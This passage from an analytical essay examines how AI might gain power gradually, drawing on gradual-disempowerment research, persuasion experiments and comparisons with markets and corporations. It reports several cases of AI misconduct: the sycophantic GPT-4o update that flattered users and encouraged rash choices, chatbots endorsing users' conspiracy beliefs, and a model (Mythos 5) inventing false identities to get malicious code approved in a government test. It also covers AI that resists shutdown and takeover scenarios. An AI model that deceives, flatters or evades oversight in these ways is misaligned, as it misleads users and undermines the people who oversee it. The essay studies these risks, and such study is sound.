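But as-if goals have the same effects as real ones only if the system still acts as if it had those goals in unfamiliar situations. A hungry animal keeps trying new ways to get food, because animals that gave up easily didn't survive. A program might pursue a goal well in situations like those in its training, then stop or repeat a useless routine when something unexpected happens. Gaining power over people who resist would involve many such surprises. If only living or conscious things can keep adapting to surprises, the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument is probably false, at least for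 machines that are neither.

This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it without settling whether the system is conscious. They can block the system's usual route to a goal, see whether it finds another, then block that one too.

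## How could AI systems gain power without seeking it?

An AI system that stops at the first obstacle could still end up in charge of a great deal if people hand it one job after another. A bank might let a program approve small loans and later large ones. A ministry might let another program draft its letters and later its regulations. Neither program has to resist anybody, and each decision to hand over more work may be sensible on its own.

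*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough decisions like these could permanently deprive humanity of its influence. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden seizure of power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a song needs listeners who pass it on. If an institution treats these people badly enough, it eventually stops working. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than voting does, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

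AI would weaken the protection by doing people's work better or more cheaply. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave few tasks to move to. Their argument depends heavily on this, because institutions would still need people if there were many jobs that only people could do or that customers insisted on people doing.

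### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. About 60% of GDP goes to workers as pay. So the economy mostly makes things for people, who mostly pay for them with what they earn at work.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40% of theirs, so consumer spending is 70. Then AI takes over work that accounts for half of all wages. Assume that output stays at 100, the saved wages go to the owners, nobody's spending habits change and the government does nothing.

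| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 70 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 27 |
| Owners' spending | 16 | 28 |
| Total consumer spending | 70 | 55 |
| Workers' share of consumer spending | 77% | 49% |

Shops used to earn most of their money from workers and now earn slightly less than half from them. Workers have also lost bargaining power, because a strike no longer stops the work that AI does. The 45 units of output that consumers don't buy have to go to something else, such as new data centres. If nobody wanted to invest that much, output would fall.

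Output probably wouldn't stay at 100, since firms adopt AI partly to produce more. Suppose it tripled to 300 and wages recovered to 60. Workers could then buy as much as before, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 60% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while having less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. That could happen if AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy until wages of 60 no longer covered rent and heating.

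In the example, income moves from some people to others, and none of it goes to an AI system. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if the owners lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because AI would make too many investment and purchasing decisions, too fast, for anyone to oversee. An owner who insisted on approving each one would face competitors with lower costs, like the baker who raised wages alone.

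Expectations could speed this up. Students who think AI will soon do most accounting may decide against four years of training. Firms then find fewer accountants to hire, which gives them another reason to buy AI software.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have needed living followers, so a belief that quickly killed everyone who held it would stop spreading. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading without doing anything for the people it affects.

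A small case from 2023 suggests how AI systems might begin to gain power without seeking it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies easily behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading, presumably because they found Sydney entertaining. Little harm resulted, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour.

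Human culture might also flourish but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas because people know when they lose a job but may not notice when their wants have changed. This is plausible but hard to test, since the public could be satisfied in either a healthy culture or a captured one. People also notice more than Sahoo suggests. Twitter users, for example, liked the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in a chronological feed. Sahoo also says that recommender algorithms have already changed election results, but the experiments on feeds did not establish this.

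### The state

The historian and sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people partly because they needed people's taxes, labour and military service. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and educated people may then demand a vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain how South Korea and Taiwan became democracies.

In the earlier example, a flat income tax would raise the same amount after AI took half the wage bill, but the workers' share of it would fall from 60% to 30%. The government would then have less reason to care whether workers were healthy, educated or employed. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens.

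The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it since the 1970s, so good institutions may survive for decades after a government comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers, police officers and officials, and AI could reduce that need as well.

Someone planning a coup would want AI soldiers because they wouldn't refuse orders. But an army might also buy them one batch at a time because they were cheaper and kept its own troops alive. Years later, a government that had never planned a coup might find it could ignore protests without worrying about whose side the soldiers would take. Something similar could happen in an office, where a clerk who sees that a rule will make a family homeless can look for an exception. If AI systems drafted and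 applied the rules, there might be no such clerk, and the rules might become too complicated for the family to challenge without an AI system of its own.

### Why institutions might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let a healthy institution restrain an unhealthy one, as when a government regulates an industry, can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. But a court eventually found that those companies had deceived the public, so the example also shows a check working, although it came about half a century late.

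Their second reply is stronger. Using one institution to repair another can make people more dependent on the first. In the example, the government could take 30 from the owners and give it to the workers, bringing consumer spending back to 70. Workers would then get half their income because the government chose to pay it, whereas employers used to pay it because they needed the workers' labor. If the workers had no way to check the government's power, Lovett and Pettit would say it dominated them, even if it never missed a payment.

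Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the same incentives affect every institution. A newspaper, a court and a bank can all save money by using AI, so probably none of them will keep enough people to correct the others.

If people lost their influence in this way, AI systems wouldn't automatically gain it. Programs that only followed instructions might together produce results that nobody wanted, much as the separate choices of homeowners and lenders did in American cities. Hayward would call this power, but Guzzini would not. If the systems also had goals, they could gain power in Abizadeh's sense without doing anything to get it. In his example, a mafia godfather's henchmen serve him before he gives an order. Institutions that could no longer run without an AI system might similarly adapt to what it favoured.

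### Two earlier accounts

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that machine learning would make us better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises his reasoning. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and this gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI improves, it will therefore pursue measurable goals well past the point where they match what we want.

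Suppose a city trains an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first it sends patrols to the right streets, and both crime and reports of it fall. Once the easy improvements are gone, it may find that a longer reporting form lowers the number further. The figures then improve, but residents are no safer. According to the post that summarises Christiano's argument, there are reasons to doubt that this is likely enough to worry about, though they aren't decisive. One is that people can notice a bad measure and change it.

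Christiano worried that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said this would happen once "almost all of the people doing anything in the world" opposed doing so. By "people," he meant AI systems. His essay also warned that training could produce patterns that try to expand their own influence, which is closer to deliberate power-seeking.

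The mathematician Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In a later version, written with Stuart Russell and quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, companies automate to act faster. They then prefer to trade with other automated companies, because businesses run by people respond too slowly. Eventually an automated mine might sell metal to an automated factory, which sells the mine its diggers. Companies in such a "production web" would no longer need people as workers or customers, so they would have no commercial reason to avoid harming them.

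Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process whose outcome doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts. He gives wars and economies as examples. The Staffordshire potteries also fit, since replacing one of the 26 owners would not have shortened the children's hours.

Automated companies might harm people even if they still obeyed their human shareholders. In the potteries, no owner could afford to do alone what all of them wanted. Shareholders of automated companies might likewise agree that the whole system was poisoning the rivers and still be unable to stop it without a law.

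In 2024 Critch estimated an additional 50% chance that, after artificial general intelligence was developed, humanity would gradually give up control in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. These numbers are his personal judgment, and the story about companies doesn't imply any particular probability or date.

Christiano's account begins with systems that pursue the wrong target, while Critch's could begin with systems that each do exactly what their owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both starting points, and add that people may be losing their influence over governments and culture at the same time.

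### How well does AI persuade people?

Campaigns and charities will need fewer volunteers if AI can do the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

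The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

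The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.

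*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which factual detail did more to make AI persuasive than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. So an AI system may not need special insight into a person's feelings to change their mind.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

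Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When the researchers offered the donors another bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect. They have not yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. Participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, whereas many voters would leave such a conversation.

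The models in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to, so the influence belonged at least partly to the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could similarly go to rich campaigns with access to the best systems, or to the companies that decide what their models argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

### When people ask chatbots what to do

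*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that should express the user's own values.

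Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, 76,000 of them would carry this risk at that rate. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

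In some conversations, the chatbot agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent these messages later regretted it and said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on or adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

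The ratings are less certain than these decimals make them look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" would count as within one level even if a person had chosen "mild". Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the group had reasons to favor either result.

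Users often asked for the chatbot's approval and built on each answer, usually without any pressure from the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed.

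On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

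Some expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off, but it did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

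This is close to what Christiano predicted. OpenAI could measure whether people liked an answer more easily than whether it was good for them, so training favoured answers people liked. Nobody at the company wanted the model to encourage impulsive decisions, and we need not suppose that the model was trying to gain influence. But OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could restore the old version, a step Christiano feared would become impossible.

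The persuasion experiments and chatbot cases don't show whether people will lose control of their institutions in the long run. Someone can take bad advice from a chatbot and still have a job, a vote and a union, while people who have never talked to a chatbot could lose all three if employers and governments stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues propose more relevant measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much elections still affect what governments do.

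### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment on sociological grounds. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how much technology controls events. In their account, he says, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and counter-movements, and sometimes reject a product because they feel it is being forced on them. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds and under different governments.

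The historian Alex Roland wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People's expectations can also change events before the technology arrives. A rumour of failure can cause a run that makes even a sound bank fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them in ten years might strike now, while a strike can still close the factory.

The conflict Jedlička expects is a good objection to any suggestion that disempowerment would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues do consider some resistance. They recommend limits on AI, taxes on its revenue and international agreements, but expect companies and governments to have growing incentives to get around them. More fundamentally, they question whether people would win, since a general strike is a serious threat to a country that runs on human labour but much less of one to a country that runs on AI. Jedlička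 is probably right that early resistance could change the outcome, but if it comes late, the conflict he expects might still happen and people might lose it.

He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and he thinks the worst disruptions might come from that expectation as well as from AI itself. So even if gradual disempowerment is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues believe, the future may not be any safer.

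### Shares, votes and taxes

People who own the machines may not need to work, but they could still lose influence. If the workers in the earlier example owned the AI that replaced them, they would lose 30 in wages and receive 30 in profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning capital doesn't guarantee influence when the economy changes quickly, using a comparison from a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution, yet it lost power to entrepreneurs.

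The comparison with the aristocrats is a warning to anyone whose wealth is in farmland, but it applies less to people who own shares in AI companies, since those companies correspond to the factories. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, not to their property. The stronger objection to relying on ownership is that shareholders may not understand what their companies are doing. Many people with pension funds already don't, and they still get paid, but only because courts and governments enforce their claims. Ownership would therefore protect people only as long as the state kept enforcing those claims.

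People could use their votes to keep the state on their side, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue and matter less as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. Politicians now compete for the votes of pensioners, most of whom no longer work or serve in the army, but pensioners live among younger people whose work and obedience the state needs, and who expect to grow old themselves. A government that cancelled elections today would have to worry that police officers would disobey for their parents' sake, but it might not have that worry if AI did the policing.

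Taxes could distribute some of the profits from AI to people who own no shares. Przeworski and Wallerstein's model suggests that a well-designed tax need not discourage investment once it is in place, though investors may cut back while they wait for it. Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important industries, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. If only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

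If a later government could decide each year how much to pay its citizens, or stop paying them, it would have great power over them. It would have less power if citizens owned their shares outright and independent courts protected that ownership. Citizens would find it easier to win those protections while the government still needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

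## Is AI power different from the power of markets and corporations?

Over centuries, people have found ways to restrain markets, companies and governments, such as minimum wages, audits and elections. These methods may need only some adjustment if AI has the same kind of power, but they could fail if its power differs in important ways.

### The case for continuity

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large AI model has more in common with a market, a bureaucracy or a library than with a person. All four condense more information than anyone could take in. The price of tin sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model sums up an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

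Any summary leaves things out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. AI models have a similar weakness, because they tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data.

A summary can also favour some people over others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give the example of grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago, who sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a more valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble organising against rules that looked technical. Someone refused a loan because of a model's risk score may have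 the same trouble.

Farrell's earlier essay *Shoggoths amongst us* (Crooked Timber, 2023) compares the market system to a slime mould that formed out of countless local markets. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.) The economist Brad DeLong takes up the idea in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, where he calls markets, bureaucracies and corporations "slow-AI". Large societies can't do without them, he writes, but they have often terrified the people caught in them. He concedes that the new AI systems are fast and adaptive, and might become autonomous. This is a big concession, because the slowness of the older systems helped give people time to respond.

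In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, likewise treats all three as kinds of artificial intelligence. He points out that each reduces the world to narrow inputs (bits, forms or prices) and finds patterns without understanding their causes. People once found markets and bureaucracies inhuman but got used to them, and he expects the same to happen with AI. He also expects AI to repeat another part of that history, in which enthusiasts presented markets and bureaucracies as neutral, failures revealed the values built into them, and governments imposed controls. Those controls took centuries to develop, and Danzig doubts there will be as much time with AI.

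Farrell and colleagues go further than Danzig or DeLong. They write that language models are no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, though they allow that future systems might be. This was easier to believe when they published it in March 2025 than it is now that Mythos 5 has invented false identities to get malicious code approved in the British government's test. They could answer that the model was recombining what people have written about deception. That may explain where the behaviour came from, but the person it tried to manipulate had the same problem either way. Companies also now connect models to tools and give them long tasks, and the resulting system may be an agent even if the model alone is not.

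### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different kind of continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. They don't want to understate its impact, but they object to utopian and dystopian predictions that treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology*, 2025). In slides for a talk on the paper, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will take decades. The paper's introduction describes a world in which people and organisations mostly keep control, and in which controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs.

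Farrell and colleagues take a slightly different view. They say explicitly that they expect large models to affect society in different ways from steam or electricity. Electricity changed how people live, but a power station doesn't sort loan applicants or sum up what they have written.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without giving it the right goals.

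Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will spread. If it took forty years to spread through hospitals, banks and courts, governments could correct many problems as they appeared. ChatGPT has gained users much faster than that, but the number of users is a poor guide to how soon AI will make important decisions. A judge who asks a chatbot to shorten an email, for example, still decides the cases.

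### An argument that also fits corporations

A common argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably conflict badly with ours, and that systems with such goals could take control of the future. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, repeats the argument with "corporations" in place of "AI systems". Corporations pursue goals, and making money is not the same as making people's lives go well. Nobody knows how to write a company charter that covers everything people care about. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. By this reasoning, corporations should be about to take control of the future, but few people think they are.

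Grace's objection also applies to much of Carlsmith's more careful version of the argument. A large oil company is better than any individual at many tasks that bring power. It makes plans and understands what it would gain by influencing legislators. So it arguably has the advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness that he describes. If corporations are not going to disempower nearly everyone, a defender of the argument has to explain what stops them and why the same thing wouldn't stop AI.

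Grace mentions three possible answers: corporations consist of people who can rein them in, they are not smart enough, or they are not coherent enough. She argues that the argument about AI then depends on these answers, and that some may apply to AI as well, though she doesn't claim that they fail. For example, a program might forecast sales very well and act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without considering every possible way to increase profits. It would have a goal in a loose sense but might never look for ways to take over a government.

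She also questions how much intelligence alone can achieve. Building the atomic bomb took the Manhattan Project's roughly hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of his century, among them. A machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann presumably wouldn't have made the work quick either, but a hundred thousand such machines might have. The danger therefore depends on how many machines there are and how well they work together, as well as on how clever each one is.

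### Airliners and Go

In 2010 a company like Boeing could design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could have designed alone, because thousands of specialists could work at once on different parts, such as the wings and the landing gear. But if Boeing had wanted to win at Go that year, it could have hired the best player in the world and played about as well as that player. A hundred more players wouldn't have helped much, because choosing a good move depends on the whole board and can't be divided into a hundred smaller jobs. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

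A company can ask many employees for ideas and use the best one, but the benefit of asking more people shrinks quickly. If ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten people's ideas will score about 115 on average, the best of a hundred about 125, and the best of a thousand about 132. This assumes that people think independently and that the boss can recognise the best idea. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most famous moves looked like a mistake to expert commentators, so a company playing Go would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

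AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, describes these limits in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms. Corporations come closest to "collective superintelligence", which can complete huge tasks by dividing them up. They lack "speed superintelligence", since no number of people could program an operating system in a minute. They also lack "quality superintelligence", because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

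AI systems have since passed people at more useful skills than Go, such as persuasion. Whether they could do the same in politics or military strategy depends partly on how much room there is to improve on human performance. Grace points out that no machine can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses. Chaos also limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, and it may limit predictions about human affairs too.

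### The systems compared

In the table, "AI in 2026" describes systems that people use now. The entries under "Hypothetical AI" describe systems that might never exist.

| Feature | Market | Large corporation | AI in 2026 | Hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | prices can change in milliseconds, factories take years | limited by how fast people think and meet | much faster than people at many tasks, less reliable on long projects | faster than people at nearly all mental work |
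| Copying | new markets need new traders | new branches need new staff | a developer can run many copies if it has enough chips | millions of expert copies |
| Unity of purpose | none | partial, since staff have their own interests | copies share training but can behave differently | copies might all work toward one goal |
| Self-improvement | people change the rules | can retrain staff but not redesign their brains | helps engineers build its successors | could design its successors without people |
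| Dependence on human labour | high, though programs do much of the trading | high | high, for chips, data centres, data and supervision | might be low |
| Members who can refuse or report | traders can leave, but others replace them | yes | staff can, and models refuse some requests | perhaps none |
| Exposure to law | governments can change its rules but can't punish it | courts can fine it and jail its managers | the law reaches developers and users | unclear |
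| Ease of shutdown | hard, since banned trade often continues illegally | courts can dissolve it | a developer can withdraw its own service but not copies that others have downloaded | might resist, or people might depend on it too much |

AI in 2026 differs most clearly from a corporation in speed and copying. A firm that wants twice as many accountants has to recruit and train them, which may take a year. A firm that uses an AI accountant can start another copy within minutes if it has the computers, but the firm still needs people to build those computers and check the accounts.

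The hypothetical system differs from a corporation in almost every row, and it is the reason many people think corporations are a poor guide to the worst risks. Readers who doubt that such a system is possible will find the comparison with corporations much more reassuring than readers who expect one within ten years. Even this system would have limits. Danzig notes that a superintelligent machine would have no knowledge without data and couldn't use weapons effectively without information about them and their targets.

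One could fill in every row without knowing whether the system has experiences.

### Human members as a brake

A corporation is limited partly by its members' own interests. A manager may turn down a profitable but illegal plan because she doesn't want to go to prison, even if the company could easily pay the fine. Directors also have a personal reason to reject a plan that would poison everyone, since it would poison them and their children.

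This protection is weaker when the harm falls on other people. Employees of cigarette companies helped mislead smokers for decades before 1996, when Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, publicly accused the company of deception about nicotine.

An organisation's members can also make it more dangerous. *AI as Social Technology* gives the example of Maoist China, where provinces overstated their harvests. The central authorities then took too much of the crop, and over 30 million people starved. More honest reports might have saved many of them.

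Still, when an organisation has many members, any one of them might object. Suppose a ministry gives an illegal order to a hundred clerks, and each clerk independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. Now suppose the ministry uses a hundred copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model is the kind that reports such orders. If all the copies behave alike, the chance that any of them reports it is only 5%.

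Real clerks influence one another, and copies of a model may respond differently to different instructions, so the gap would usually be smaller. A developer could also train a model to refuse illegal orders, and all hundred copies might then refuse. That would be a stronger check than most offices have now, but it would depend on a single training process, and a ministry that disliked the result could look for another model.

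Some people hope that AI will remove a limit on leaders' control over their organizations. *AI as Social Technology* quotes Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He wrote that orders lose some accuracy at every level of a company, but that a chief executive will be able to say "jump" to millions of AI agents and they will ask "how high?" in unison. He noted that this technology was arriving as Republicans were promoting the theory that a president has absolute control over the executive branch.

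Farrell and Shalizi doubt that government could work this way. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and officials could not use a formula to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Staff at every level of a bureaucracy make such choices and adjust to one another. A leader who replaced them with perfectly obedient programs would therefore lose their judgment as well as their resistance. This is a good reason to expect bad administration, but a ruler who mainly wanted obedience might accept it.

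### Is AI an actor in its own right?

The law already treats a company as a participant in society, separate from the people in it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems should be treated similarly, as a fourth kind of societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. They say this claim is about how the systems function and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, just as the law can treat a company as a person without supposing it has experiences.

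Something is an actor on their test if others have to plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. They give the example of a bank that freezes a customer's account because a fraud-detection system flagged it. The customer has to deal with that decision even if nobody at the bank can explain it.

A market seems to pass most of this test, since a coffee farmer has to plan around the price of coffee and can't override it. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues deny that markets act, because a price emerges from many people's choices rather than from one organised thing with clear boundaries. A fraud-detection system has such boundaries, and regulators can inspect it or order a bank to change it. This seems a reasonable way to use the word "actor". Markets could still have power, though, if things other than actors can have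 it, and Hayward would say that structures can.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power: economic power, power over what counts as fact, power over how people interpret the facts, recognised authority, and physical force. They think AI's power is most obvious in how people learn and interpret facts. People accept AI's authority only as long as they trust the institutions that use it and believe that it is neutral and efficient. A government that loses trust can hold hearings, apologise and change its policies, but an AI system has to rely on people to do this for it.

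Some of their examples undermine the claim that others can't easily override these systems. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after protests the government dropped it within days. Amazon scrapped a recruiting program that had learned to downgrade CVs containing the word "women's". In both cases, people with ordinary authority removed the system once they decided to. The grading algorithm was also a fairly simple statistical procedure, much simpler than an AI model such as Mythos 5.

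The claim is more convincing for systems that an institution relies on. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train staff to work with it, which makes removing it disruptive. But a payroll program can be just as hard to remove, and few people would call it an actor. The claim is probably most convincing for systems that are hard to replace and also choose among many possible actions without detailed instructions.

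### Two mistakes about precedent

Humanity has survived centuries of living with large, powerful organisations, but this is evidence that it will survive AI only if the things that kept corporations in check will also restrain AI. If corporations have stayed within limits because they act slowly enough for people to respond and need millions of willing employees, we can learn little from their history about a system that is fast and needs hardly anyone.

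The precedents also caused harm, as the Chinese famine shows. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier social technologies eventually gained safeguards, such as libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks, but only because people worked for them over a long time. Anyone who predicts from this history that AI will turn out well has to assume that people will do that work again.

Others conclude that corporations are the only real danger. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that Silicon Valley's fear of superintelligent AI reflects its own form of capitalism, in which companies pursue growth regardless of the consequences. He may be right about why the fear appeals to people there, but that doesn't show the fear is unjustified. The comparison could even make AI more worrying. If companies have done great harm despite having human members who could object, a system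 with similarly narrow goals and no such members might do more.

Farrell and colleagues have a more practical reason to focus on present institutions: they think talk of superintelligence distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as giving a few owners the chance to take most of the benefits. This is a fair worry, because attention is limited. But some measures would help with both these problems and those superintelligence might cause. Outside audits, for example, could reveal that a company is cheating its customers or that its AI system is doing something the company didn't want.

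### AI inside companies and markets

Danzig thinks the most immediate problems will come from how markets and bureaucracies use machine intelligence. This is plausible because companies and AI systems can make up for each other's weaknesses. An AI system today can't own a building or sue anyone, and Grace notes that the money from its work usually goes to its owners. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but it is slow and depends on its staff.

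Suppose a lender employs 500 debt collectors and wants them to be harsher with people who are behind on their payments. It has to retrain them, some will quietly ignore the new policy, and one may tell a newspaper. If it uses AI callers instead, a manager can change their instructions in the afternoon and every call can follow them that evening. The lender still has the legal right to collect the money. If harsher calls bring in more, it can offer cheaper loans than its rivals, who may have to copy it to stay in business. The borrower then faces the lender's legal rights, the software's speed and the pressure of the market together.

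AI may also change the balance between markets and governments. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay that builds on Danzig's work, predicts that investors will adopt AI faster than states and so gain more influence over governments. Danzig reported in 2022 that machines already initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades. Liz Truss's government had a few days to respond to rising bond yields in 2022, and a future government might have less time. But the essay notes that the Chinese state has partly brought its markets under control, so the balance could move the other way in some countries. It also suggests that AI agents trading and negotiating with one another could develop a logic that serves neither investors nor governments.

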